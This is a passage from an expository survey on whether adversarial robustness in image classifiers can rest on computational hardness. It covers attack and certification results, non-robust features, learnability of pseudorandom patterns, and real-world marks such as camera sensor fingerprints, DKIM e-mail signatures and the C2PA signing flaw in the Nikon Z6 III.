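Most published accuracies under attack come from AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank networks, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 entries for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a network by Bartoldson and co-authors in first place, with about 74% accuracy under attack.

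Certified accuracies are far lower. For the competition's hard-to-certify task, Kaulen trained networks to make certification possible and ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for up to 1,000 seconds each. At ε = 8/255, the better of two networks reached a certified accuracy of 35.49%. This may not be the record, since another approach, Lipschitz-based methods, leads at this ε according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

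Lipschitz-based networks limit how fast their scores can change as the image changes, so they can certify robustness without a search. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for changes measured by Euclidean length. If the scores never move further than the image does, the certified distance is the top score's lead over the runner-up, divided by √2. With a lead of 0.4, no change shorter than about 0.28 can alter the answer.

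The 74% and 35% figures describe different networks, so the 39-point gap between them does not measure how many adversarial examples attackers cannot find. The certified network labels only 57% of unaltered images correctly, so its accuracy under attack could never come close to 74%. Its undecided images make up 1.34% of the test set, so its robust accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%. Hidden adversarial examples could therefore account for at most 1.34 points.

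The range is wider at the smaller budget of 2/255. One of Kaulen's networks had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% of images undecided. The network with 74% accuracy under attack is much larger than any of these, and its designers did not train it to be easy to certify. No one knows how many of the images that survive AutoAttack have an adversarial example.

### Why an undecided image is not evidence of hardness

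Even when an image has no adversarial example, a verifier can run out of time because the proof is long. Brau and colleagues stress that a network can be very hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it. They also cite a proof that complete verification is NP-complete for networks of rectified linear units, though this result covers only the worst case.

Whether an image ends up undecided also depends on the software. Tjeng and colleagues ran the same MNIST network through three solvers. One settled every image, while another timed out on almost 4% of them. When they set most of the smallest weights in a different network to zero, the share of undecided images fell from 16% to 3%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network into one that gives exactly the same answers but is harder to verify. The adversarial examples stay the same,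 so verification time is a poor measure of how hard they are to find.

Exact search has a more basic limitation as a test for computational robustness. If the search finds an adversarial example, an attacker can find it too with the same amount of computation. If the search runs out of time, it remains unknown whether one exists. Exact search can therefore show that a gap is small, or that an example takes hours to find instead of seconds, but it cannot produce an example that no feasible attacker could find. Showing that such an example exists would require a proof that does not depend on finding it. The signed tasks allow such a proof because a valid signature is known to exist for each message. For photographs, concentration of measure could in principle provide one, but the measured limits are too weak.

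### Defences that resisted attacks for a while

Some defences stop gradient-based attacks without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier first rounds each pixel value to one of ten levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect after rounding, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in. An attacker can get around this by rounding as usual when computing the network's output but ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient.

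Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defences of this kind in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways these defences hide the gradient. Some contain a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. Some add randomness, which makes the gradient noisy, and some use such long chains of computation that the gradient becomes vanishingly small or enormous. Athalye and his co-authors developed an attack for each type, tested the attacks on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, and circumvented seven.

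Before these attacks, the defences could have seemed computationally robust, because the usual fast attacks failed to find adversarial examples against them. The new attacks succeeded because they suited the defence, and they needed nothing like an exhaustive search. Brau and colleagues describe the same pattern for later defences that clean up the input or try to detect manipulated images. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten such detectors in 2017.

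The traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition are a similar example. They round many internal values to +1 or −1, so they have almost no useful gradient. In 45 cases, the winner found 36 counterexamples, the runner-up found 22, and the third-placed tool found one. Someone with only the third tool might have concluded that these networks were very hard to fool.

Failed attacks are some evidence that a defence is computationally hard to break. Cryptographers trust their assumptions partly because many people have tried to break them for decades. The evidence is much weaker for an image defence that has survived a few months of standard attacks, and the record of similar defences suggests that it is more likely to be broken by a better attack than to be computationally hard to break.

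### Which networks exact search can reach

The networks with exact results are not typical. The largest in Tjeng and colleagues' study had 107,496 units, and the classifiers with record results under attack are much bigger. Competition tools proved all 18 cases for a network with 138 million parameters, but some of them allowed the attacker to change only one pixel.

Many of the networks were also trained to be easy to verify, which tends to keep their units from switching within the budget. Tjeng and colleagues tested two networks of identical design at ε = 0.1. In the network trained for certificates, about 121 units could switch for a typical image, and the solver decided every image. In the network trained on PGD's adversarial examples, about 546 could switch, and the solver left 3% of the images undecided. It found only 11 adversarial examples that PGD had missed, but up to 300 more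 could be among the undecided images. Training for certificates may remove the irregularities that make adversarial examples hard for fast attacks to find, so the small gaps in certified networks may not carry over to others.

Fast attacks already fool undefended networks on nearly every image, so exact search can find few additional failures. A gap between the two is possible only in networks that resist fast attacks but have not been certified, and exact search performs worst on these networks.

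An exact search also tests only one classifier. Even if photographs contained a mark that worked like a signature, a network that never learned to check it would get no protection from it, and the search would find no gap between fast attacks and exhaustive search.

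## Whether learning algorithms find hidden patterns

Exact search cannot reveal patterns that a network never learned, so other experiments examine training. Some look in photographs for patterns that networks use but people miss. Some track which patterns a network learns first, and others plant a difficult pattern in artificial data and check whether a network can learn it.

### Patterns in photographs that people cannot see

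Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attackers often exploit real patterns in the data. They call any function that turns an image into a number a feature. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that f is correlated with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker changes every image, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful, like the extra coordinate that reveals the label in Bubeck and colleagues' hidden-subspace task.

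To separate the two kinds of feature in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10:

1. They trained a network and treated the values in its last hidden layer as the features it uses.
2. For each training photograph x with label y, they picked another training photograph at random.
3. They altered that second photograph in 1,000 small steps until its last-layer values were close to those of x.
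4. They stored the altered photograph with the label y.

The second photograph has nothing to do with y, so on average only the features that the network uses can predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues call the result a robust dataset if the network came from adversarial training, which trains on altered images, and a non-robust dataset if it came from ordinary training. They trained new networks on each dataset in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test photographs. The budgets limit the Euclidean length of the change.

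| Training data and method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack, length 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original photographs, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust dataset, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

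Ordinary training produced a partly robust network when the data contained mainly the features that a robust network uses. The usual networks are therefore fragile at least partly because of their training data.

Their second experiment used images that look mislabelled. For each training photograph they chose a wrong class, ran PGD until an ordinary network assigned the photograph to that class, and stored the altered photograph under the wrong label. The change had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, which is about 0.009 per value on a scale from 0 to 1 if spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A person would see, for example, an ordinary picture of a cat labelled "deer".

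Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels. Accuracy was 63.3% when the wrong classes were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. It was 43.7% when the wrong class was always the next one in the list, so every cat was labeled a deer. On Restricted ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with the next class in the list.

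The version with the fixed shift is the stronger evidence because everything a person would recognise in its images points to the wrong label. A network that learned those recognisable features would call every real cat a deer and score close to zero. The 43.7% must have come from the tiny alterations, so those alterations contain patterns that also occur in photographs of real deer.

People can't see these patterns, but ordinary training finds them, so they are not hidden in the cryptographic sense. Unlike a digital signature, they are also easy to forge, since an attacker can write them into an image with 100 gradient steps.

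The results also only partly match tasks that combine a brittle signal the learner can find with a robust pattern it can't. Ilyas and colleagues found the brittle signal in photographs but no sign of an unlearnable robust pattern. Their adversarially trained network learned enough robust patterns to stay 71% accurate under attack.

### How much the non-robust features explain

In the random version of the mislabelled experiment, the attack could add faint traces of robust features to the images. To measure this leakage, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on only ten simple features that are provably robust to changes of length 0.25. It reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images when the wrong labels were random, so robust features can account for some of the accuracy in that version of the experiment. With the fixed shift it reached 6.81%, which is worse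 than guessing, and Goh found no leakage.

Some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, changed the attack so that it pushed one network towards a wrong class while keeping ten separately trained networks on the right one. The attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but a freshly trained network made the same mistake on only 0.8% of the images, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelled experiment, shifting each class label by a fixed amount. The new network's accuracy on correctly labelled photographs was 23.7% when it was trained on images from PGD and 2.5% when it was trained on images from his attack.

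He also showed that such flaws can arise when the data has no brittle pattern at all. Each of his toy images is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule tolerates changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping the training early gave a robust network.

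In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that flaws of this kind exist. They say they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing a network's flaws would not remove those examples.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each kind of adversarial example is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and compared the copies' answers on an image before and after the attack. If the answers change as much as they would between ordinary images of the two classes, the attack has altered a feature of the data. If they barely change, the attack has found a flaw in one network. A sizeable share of successful attacks exploited such flaws when only small changes to the image were allowed,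 but most used features of the data when larger changes were allowed.

After harmless random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts, the network still put 95% of ordinary PGD examples in the attacker's intended class, but it went back to the correct label for about 86% of the examples built not to carry over to other networks.

Both kinds of flaw are easy to find by following gradients, so neither is evidence of computational robustness. An attacker who cannot see the network would struggle to exploit flaws unique to it, but that protection comes from keeping the network secret.

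Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether non-robust features are properties of photographs in general or only of one way of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they tried three methods that learn without labels: matching two altered versions of the same image, filling in missing parts, and removing added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier on top of each trained model and divided its accuracy by what the same method achieves on the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these methods and ordinary training was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to learning from labels. Whether an algorithm finds a pattern in the data can therefore depend on what it is trained to do.

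Training on the robust dataset also gives less protection than the original experiment suggested. Li and colleagues trained a network on such a dataset and measured 12.37% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. Crawford and colleagues measured 2.0% at ε = 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training on the original data, and found that robust datasets still contain non-robust features.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions to hold them separately, so the features interfere. An attacker can then change one feature by slightly changing many unrelated ones that overlap with it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account with the earlier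 one. In artificial data where the experimenters chose in advance which features were robust, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the non-robust ones, which left it with fewer features to store.

### Simple statistics first

Patterns in data differ in how many measurements one has to look at together to see them. The average brightness of a pixel is a first-order statistic, the correlation between two pixels is a second-order one, and higher-order statistics involve three or more values. Suppose two bits are coin flips and a third bit is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Each bit is 1 half the time, and any two of them agree half the time, so one can see the rule only by looking at all three bits together.

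Higher-order patterns are harder to search for because there are more combinations of values to check. The 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image form about 4.7 million pairs and 4.8 billion triples.

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) tested which statistics a network uses at each stage of training. They made three imitations of CIFAR-10. The crudest draws each class from a Gaussian that matches the real class's averages and pairwise correlations but has no higher-order structure, so the images look like coloured smears. The other two come from image generators, one better than the other. They trained the same network from the same starting weights on the real data and on each imitation, testing it on real photographs throughout training.

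The network trained on Gaussian images was as accurate as the one trained on photographs for about the first 50 steps. The network trained on the weaker generator's images kept up for about 1,000 steps, and the one trained on the better generator's images for about 2,000. So the network trained on photographs apparently gained nothing from their higher-order structure in the first 50 steps.

For a single artificial neuron, Refinetti and colleagues derived the order of learning mathematically. The neuron first separates the classes by the difference between their averages. It then corrects for how the inputs vary together, and fourth-order statistics improve its classification rule further.

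In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on artificial ones. In one test, they shifted each pixel's values in images of one class to match those of another class. A Pekinese dog with the pixel statistics of goldfish still plainly looks like a dog, with slightly redder fur. Between roughly 16 and 4,096 training steps, networks tended to assign such images to the class that supplied the statistics, most strongly at about 512 steps.

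In another test, the images matched the averages and pairwise correlations of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. Digits made this way are still readable, but the CIFAR-10 images look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs to a person. Networks still classify these CIFAR-10 images well early in training but lose the ability later.

Belrose and colleagues prove that the same idea applies to text, where the counterpart of a low-order statistic is the frequency of single tokens (words or parts of words) or short token sequences. They tested language models on artificial text that reproduces only the frequencies of single tokens or pairs. The models first got better at predicting this text and then worse, as the image networks had. Later in training they improved again, because they had learned to estimate a passage's statistics from its earlier tokens.

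A learner that starts from simple statistics can find a complicated pattern if simpler patterns lead to it. Suppose the inputs are strings of 1,000 bits, and ten secret positions always contain an even number of ones. If every smaller combination of bits looks random, a learner may have to try up to 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten positions. But suppose the first two secret positions also contain an even number of ones slightly more than half the time, as do the first three, the first four and so on. The learner can then find the first two by checking 499,500 pairs and add one position at a time, which takes about 507,000 checks in all.

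The constructions that hide a pattern from the learner are designed to remove these lower steps. In the hidden-subspace task, for example, the low moments of both classes match those of Gaussian noise. Photographs clearly have useful structure at low orders, but some of their patterns may still have no simpler version that leads a learner to them. The training experiments can show only the order in which a network learns the patterns it does learn, because a pattern it never learns does not affect the accuracy curve.

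### Patterns planted to be hard

Artificial data allows a stricter test, because the experimenter knows that a pattern is there. Random-number generators are a convenient source. A linear congruential generator produces each number from the previous one by the rule

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + c mod m,

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a starting value of 1, the sequence continues 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9. It looks irregular, but odd and even numbers alternate, and the remainders after division by 4 repeat the cycle 1, 0, 3, 2.

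In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the network design behind most language models, on many such sequences. They tested the networks on sequences with new values of a and c, so the networks had to work out the rule from the preceding numbers. The networks succeeded for moduli up to 2³² when the modulus was the same as in training, and up to 2¹⁶ when the modulus was also new. Tao and colleagues found that the networks had learned to split the modulus into factors and handle numbers digit by digit, which exploits short cycles like those in the example.

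These sequences are easy to predict by other means. Anyone who knows m can usually recover a from three consecutive numbers, because x₃ − x₂ equals a·(x₂ − x₁) mod m. In the example, the first three numbers give 3 = a·7 mod 16, so a = 5.

Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers on permuted congruential generators, which scramble an internal number by shifting, rotating and cutting its bits before output. The transformers had up to 50 million parameters and trained on up to 5 billion tokens. They predicted unseen sequences for moduli up to 2²². They also succeeded when the generator output only one bit at a time. Tao and Barkeshli say these tasks go beyond published classical attacks.

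This success was on small generators. A modulus of 2²² allows about 4.2 million internal states, and the largest training sets contained over a thousand times as many tokens. Generators in everyday use commonly have at least 2⁶⁴ states. The generators tested were also of a kind built for speed and even-looking output, not secrecy, so success on them is weak evidence about cryptographic generators.

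Passing statistical tests is likewise much weaker than being pseudorandom. Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, prove that a transformer working step by step can imitate the Mersenne Twister, a widely used generator, and report that numbers from transformer-based generators passed most of the randomness tests published by NIST, the US standards institute. But the NIST tests are a fixed list, while a pseudorandom string has to pass every efficient test. Anyone who knows how the Mersenne Twister works can predict the rest of its output after seeing 624 consecutive numbers.

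A network can also fail to learn a pattern that another method finds easily. One example is parity, where the label is 1 if a secret set of positions in the input contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Elementary algebra quickly recovers the set from a little over 1,000 labelled strings of 1,000 bits.

A learner that can only ask for averages, as in the statistical query model, has almost no chance of finding a hidden parity. For any question it asks, the squared correlations between that question and all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible parities add up to at most 1. If the answers are accurate to one part in a thousand, at most a million parities can noticeably affect the answer, so each question rules out at most about a million candidates. Networks trained by gradient descent rely largely on averages of this kind, so a network's failure to learn a parity reflects the training method and is not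 evidence that the pattern is hard for every efficient algorithm.

Adding noise defeats the simple algebra too. In the learning with errors problem, a secret list of numbers s stays fixed, and each example consists of a random list a and the number

b = a·s + e mod q,

where a·s is the sum of the products of matching entries and e is a small random error. Cryptographers believe that for suitable sizes no efficient algorithm can tell these examples from random numbers. Several encryption schemes meant to withstand quantum computers depend on this belief.

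In *SALSA*, Wenger and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to predict b from a. They showed that the networks can learn modular arithmetic and can tell the examples from random data. They also used partly trained networks to recover the secret, which doesn't require predicting b perfectly. For instance, if changing one entry of a never affects a network's prediction, the matching entry of s is probably 0.

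The attack works on secrets that are small and sparse, meaning that most entries are 0. Sparse secrets are much easier to find because there are far fewer of them. Only 341,376 lists of 128 bits have exactly three ones, out of 2¹²⁸ lists in total. *NoMod* (2025) describes two successors to the attack. PICANTE first applies lattice reduction, a standard cryptanalysis method, to the examples, which lets the attack work on larger problems. VERDE improves that step and handles a broader range of secrets. Much of the progress therefore came from mathematics that people supplied before training the network.

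So the networks did well when the hidden state or secret had few possible values, or when people had simplified the problem first. No network in these results found a pattern that cryptographers consider securely hidden. But the successes show that learning algorithms can sometimes find patterns in data that looks random to a person or passes standard tests of randomness.

### What noise and compression leave open

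Each experiment in this section is an efficient test, since it ran on a computer in a reasonable time. A pattern hidden from every efficient test would therefore look like noise in all of them. In the pseudorandom strips, for example, a network trained on the 1,000 bits alone would stay at 50% accuracy. A network's remaining errors on photographs could come from too little data, a poor algorithm, ambiguous pictures or a hidden pattern, and the error rate alone cannot distinguish these causes. There is a separate dispute about whether a pattern that no test could detect is a meaningful hypothesis.

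A signature-like mark could help the defender, and anyone who tried the right check would find it. But a learning algorithm that improves a rule little by little is unlikely to arrive at that check. A slightly wrong signature check usually rejects genuine signatures along with forged ones, so a nearly right rule performs no better than a completely wrong one. Parities have the same property, since leaving out a single position gives a rule that is right half the time. If networks found no such mark in photographs, that would therefore be only weak evidence that none exists.

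Natural data can be compressed, but this does not show that it has no hidden patterns. Lossless compression programs shorten files by exploiting regularities, so if one halves the size of a photograph, the photograph must contain regularities that an efficient algorithm can use. The compressed file may still contain both true randomness and patterns that the program did not exploit.

For example, a file might contain 500 zeros followed by 500 bits that a pseudorandom generator produced from a 128-bit seed. A good compression program would shrink the zeros to almost nothing and leave the other 500 bits alone, so the compressed file would be slightly over half the original length. Someone who knew the seed could describe the whole file with those 128 bits and a short program. If coin flips replaced the generator's output, the file would compress to the same length, and no efficient program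 could reliably tell which of the two files had the shorter description.

Noise could explain much of the remainder in photographs. Light reaches a camera sensor in random amounts, and the electronics add further noise, so the least significant digits of the pixel values would be hard to compress even if they contained no hidden pattern. Compression results are consistent with this explanation, but they would be equally consistent with some of the remainder coming from a pattern that no efficient program can find.

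## Real data that already carries keys and signatures

Some of the apparent noise in a photograph is a pattern that differs from one camera to the next. E-mails, some photographs and some machine-written text also carry deliberately added marks. Judging by the artificial tasks, a mark that could protect a classifier should be short compared with the perturbation budget, depend on the whole input, be quick to check without a secret, be infeasible to forge, and survive harmless noise. Each of these real marks lacks at least one of those properties.

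### The noise of a camera sensor

The pixels of a camera sensor respond slightly differently to light because manufacturing is imperfect. A pixel whose response is 1% too high records 101 where it should record 100, and 202 where it should record 200. These percentage errors stay the same from one photograph to the next, so they form a fingerprint of the sensor, which forensic examiners use to link photographs to cameras.

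Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, describe how to estimate the fingerprint. For each photograph Iᵢ, a program removes the noise and subtracts the cleaned picture from the original, which leaves a residual Wᵢ. It then combines the residuals pixel by pixel:

K̂ = Σ WᵢIᵢ / Σ Iᵢ².

The random noise differs between photographs and mostly cancels, while the fingerprint adds up.

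To test a new photograph, the program checks whether its residual correlates with K̂. Even a weak pattern is enough because there are so many pixels. Suppose the fingerprint shifts a typical pixel by 1 brightness level, while random noise shifts it by 5. The residual's correlation with the true fingerprint is then about 0.2. Its correlation with an unrelated fingerprint would typically be around 0.001 over a million pixels.

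Nobody put this mark into photographs, so it is the closest thing in natural data to a hidden key. But anyone with enough photographs from a camera can copy it. The attacker computes an estimate K̂ of the mark from pictures the owner has posted online, then multiplies another picture by 1 + αK̂, where α sets the strength of the copy.

*Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (Geradts, 2026) tested this on 100 pairs of simulated cameras. In each trial the attacker had ten photographs from the target camera and adjusted α until a picture from the other camera scored high enough to count as a match. The typical change per pixel was about 0.1% of the full brightness range, roughly a thirtieth of the usual budget of 8/255.

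But the copy leaves a trace, because each photograph the attacker uses contributes some of its own random noise to K̂, and that noise ends up in the forgery. In the triangle test of Goljan and his co-authors, the camera's owner looks for this noise by comparing the forgery with each photograph the attacker might have used. If the two are more alike than their shared fingerprint can explain, the attacker probably used that photograph. If the owner has none of those photographs, two forgeries made with the same K̂ are enough, because they share its leftover noise.

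In Geradts's simulation, the triangle test caught every forgery at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent pictures. A fixed cut-off, chosen without checking how innocent pictures score, wrongly flagged 13%. Geradts warns that the thresholds would not carry over to real cameras. Newer attacks that use generative networks to transfer fingerprints weaken the trace that the test relies on.

The triangle test is a statistical defence that weakens as the attacker gets more data. Goljan and colleagues had the attacker estimate the fingerprint from 20, 50 or 100 photographs, and found that the more photographs the attacker used, the harder it was to identify them. A digital signature doesn't weaken in this way as the attacker collects more signed messages.

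The fingerprint also carries no information about the picture's content. An attacker who changes a few pixels of a cat photograph so that a classifier labels it "dog" leaves almost all of the fingerprint in place. The altered picture still matches the camera that took it, so the attacker does not need to forge anything.

Using the fingerprint might even make a classifier less robust. If all the cat pictures in a training set came from one phone, a network could learn to recognise cats by that phone's sensor noise. An attacker could then copy the noise onto a picture of a dog to make the network classify it as a cat. The fingerprint would be a non-robust feature of the kind Ilyas and colleagues describe.

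The fingerprint is also harder to read on recent smartphones, because the phone's software heavily processes each picture before saving it. In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) collected 1,200 photographs from 30 phones by three manufacturers. They scored each test photograph against the fingerprint of its own phone and those of other phones with the same model and software version. The two sets of scores overlapped substantially, especially for the iPhone 17 Pro Max. This is partly because fingerprints from phones of the same model share a component unrelated to the individual sensor.

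*Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) reports a similar problem, tracing false matches between phones to diagonal patterns in pictures from several Galaxy models. Loison and colleagues obtained better matches by subtracting a photograph's average score against other phones of the same model. The individual fingerprint therefore seems to survive the processing, though examiners need data from other phones of that model to isolate it.

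### Light scattered through a token

A sensor's fingerprint is easy to copy partly because every photograph contains it. In 2002, Pappu and co-authors proposed a physical object that would be much harder to copy, which they called a physical one-way function. *Linear and non-linear machine learning attacks on physical unclonable functions* (Lachner, 2023) describes how they stirred glass spheres about half a millimetre across into clear epoxy and let it harden. Laser light scatters off the spheres and forms an irregular pattern of bright and dark spots, called a speckle pattern, which a program converts into a string of bits. Moving the laser or changing its angle gives a different string. Each setting of the laser is called a challenge, and the resulting string is the response.

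The token resists copying because nobody controls where the spheres settle, and small differences in their positions change the speckle pattern. Even the maker cannot produce a second token that behaves the same way.

An attacker might still try to predict the responses without copying the token. Rührmair, Hilgers and colleagues (2013), in *Optical PUFs Reloaded*, tested this on tokens of the same kind. They recorded 100,000 speckle patterns from each of three tokens, and none of the several learning methods they tried succeeded. Support vector machines that predicted single bits of the pattern were wrong about half the time, no better than guessing.

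This failure could have two causes. The responses might be nearly independent of one another, so the attacker has too little information and more computing would not help. Rührmair and colleagues observed something like this, with different laser positions mostly lighting up different regions of the token. Or the recorded responses might determine the others, but in a way nobody can calculate.

A rough count suggests that limits on computing power matter, at least against an attacker with a great many responses. Pappu and co-authors reported about 2.4 × 10¹⁰ challenges with unrelated responses. Each response has thousands of bits, so together they have more than 10¹³. Rührmair and colleagues estimate that a token contains at most about 10¹¹ regions large enough to affect the light. If each region is either glass or glue, the token holds at most about 10¹¹ bits of information, so the responses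 cannot all be independent. An unbounded attacker who had seen enough of them could in principle work out the token's structure and predict the others. An efficient attacker would have to simulate the scattering, which Rührmair and colleagues consider too laborious in practice, though nobody has proved that no shortcut exists.

A slower attack, which needs no clever computing, is to record all the token's responses. At a few thousand bits each, they would fit on one or two large hard disks, but recording them at one per second would take about 750 years. Rührmair and colleagues regard a complete read-out as the most viable attack on this type of token. The protection comes from limiting the attacker's time with the token, so it is neither information-theoretic nor computational in the cryptographer's sense.

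Later designs have far more challenges but turned out to be easier to predict. They keep the laser fixed and place a small screen in front of the token. Each of the screen's k pixels can let light through or block it, which gives 2ᵏ challenges. In ordinary materials light waves add up, so the wave that reaches a point on the camera is the sum of the waves from the open pixels. The camera records the square of that sum's size. The response at each point therefore depends on only k(k + 1)/2 unknown numbers, one for each pixel and one for each pair of pixels. With 100 pixels, 5,050 well-chosen challenges determine the responses to all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰).

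Rührmair and colleagues built such a device and predicted its raw speckle patterns by this kind of learning. Albright, Gelfand and Dixon (2023), in *Polynomial Bounds for Learning Noisy Optical Physical Unclonable Functions*, proved that the attack also works in polynomial time when the measurements are noisy and the material departs slightly from simple addition of waves. They leave open whether strongly non-linear materials would resist. The speckle from these devices looks random and the number of possible inputs is astronomical, but anyone who knows the physics can easily learn to predict the patterns.

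The token's natural disorder serves as a key. Rührmair and colleagues also mention research that authenticates documents and packages by shining a laser on ordinary paper. But these methods don't carry over to a classifier that receives files. To check a token, somebody has to keep a private list of challenges and responses and send a fresh challenge each time. If the classifier accepted one recorded speckle pattern as proof, an attacker could attach a copy of the recording to any input, even if the token itself were hard to copy.

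### Signed e-mail

E-mail is the most familiar kind of data that arrives with a digital signature. Under a standard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the server that sends a message for a domain such as example.org computes a hash of the body, which is a short string that changes if the body changes. The server signs this hash together with selected header fields, such as the sender and the subject, and adds the signature to the message. The receiving server checks the signature with the domain's public key, which the domain publishes in the internet's directory of domain names.

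The e-mail signature comes closer to the artificial tasks than any other mark in this section. It is short, it normally covers the whole body, anyone can check it, and an efficient attacker cannot forge it. It is also simpler than the recipe that Garg and colleagues use, because each message doesn't need to contain a key. The receiver gets the key from a separate source, which the attacker cannot change by editing the message.

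Harmless changes cause the most trouble. A mailing list that adds a line such as "To unsubscribe, click here" changes the message body, so the signature no longer matches. DKIM has a setting that ignores differences in spacing, but it doesn't cover added sentences, even harmless ones. Some legitimate mail also has no signature.

For these reasons, the DKIM standard advises receivers not to reject a message just because its signature is missing or invalid. This removes much of the protection that the artificial tasks get from the reject symbol. If a mail server treats an invalid signature like a missing one, the altered message goes to the ordinary spam filter, which has to classify it by its content. A companion standard, DMARC, lets a domain owner ask receivers to refuse mail that claims to come from the domain but fails authentication, which restores something like the reject symbol for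 that domain.

A valid signature doesn't mean that a message is wanted, since a spammer can register a domain, publish a key and sign every message correctly. Spam filters therefore use the signature mainly to identify the responsible domain, then judge the message by its content and the domain's past behaviour. Other senders cannot sign in a domain's name, so a filter can build up a record for each domain without their messages damaging it.

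### Signed photographs

The C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, does something similar for pictures. A camera or editing program attaches a record of how the file was made and a hash of the picture, and signs both. Software that opens the file can check the signature and whether the signer holds a certificate from an authority it trusts. heise online's *Photo news* compares this with the certificates behind the padlock in a web browser.

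Changing a single pixel value breaks the link between the picture and the signature. Saving a smaller copy breaks it too, unless the program supports the standard and signs a new record. Websites and programs can also strip the record from the file. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and a classifier that rejected every unsigned photograph would reject pictures from most existing cameras. Nikon, which in 2021 became the first camera maker to join the coalition, lists one compatible model, the Z6III, on its page about the service.

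The Nikon Z6 III also put valid signatures on misleading pictures. Nikon added C2PA signing in a firmware update in August 2025. Within days, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) described a flaw in the mode that combines several exposures into one picture. The camera would sign the combined picture even if one exposure came from a camera without the signing feature. Adam Horshack, who discovered the flaw, later got the camera to sign an entirely AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

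Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. This stopped more users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign pictures. Nikon then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World reported in *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revocation works only if the software that checks a picture consults the list of revoked certificates, and heise online noted that other checking sites still accepted the falsified pictures. Revocation also discredits honest photographs signed with the same certificates.

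The camera signed the picture for Horshack, so he did not need to break the signature scheme by finding a secret key or solving a hard problem. The proofs for the artificial tasks assume that the source signs only what it is supposed to sign, which is not an assumption about computational hardness. Fixing the flaw would not remove the difficulty entirely. Even a camera that works perfectly will sign a photograph of a screen, because that is a true record of the light that reached its sensor.

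### Watermarks in generated images and text

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it remains when somebody strips the file's record. One way to watermark an image is to add a faint pattern across all its pixels and later test for it by correlation. Goljan and colleagues point out that a sensor fingerprint is essentially an accidental watermark of this kind, and that attacks for copying watermarks work on fingerprints too. Conversely, someone who can estimate a watermark from many marked images may be able to paste it onto an unmarked one.

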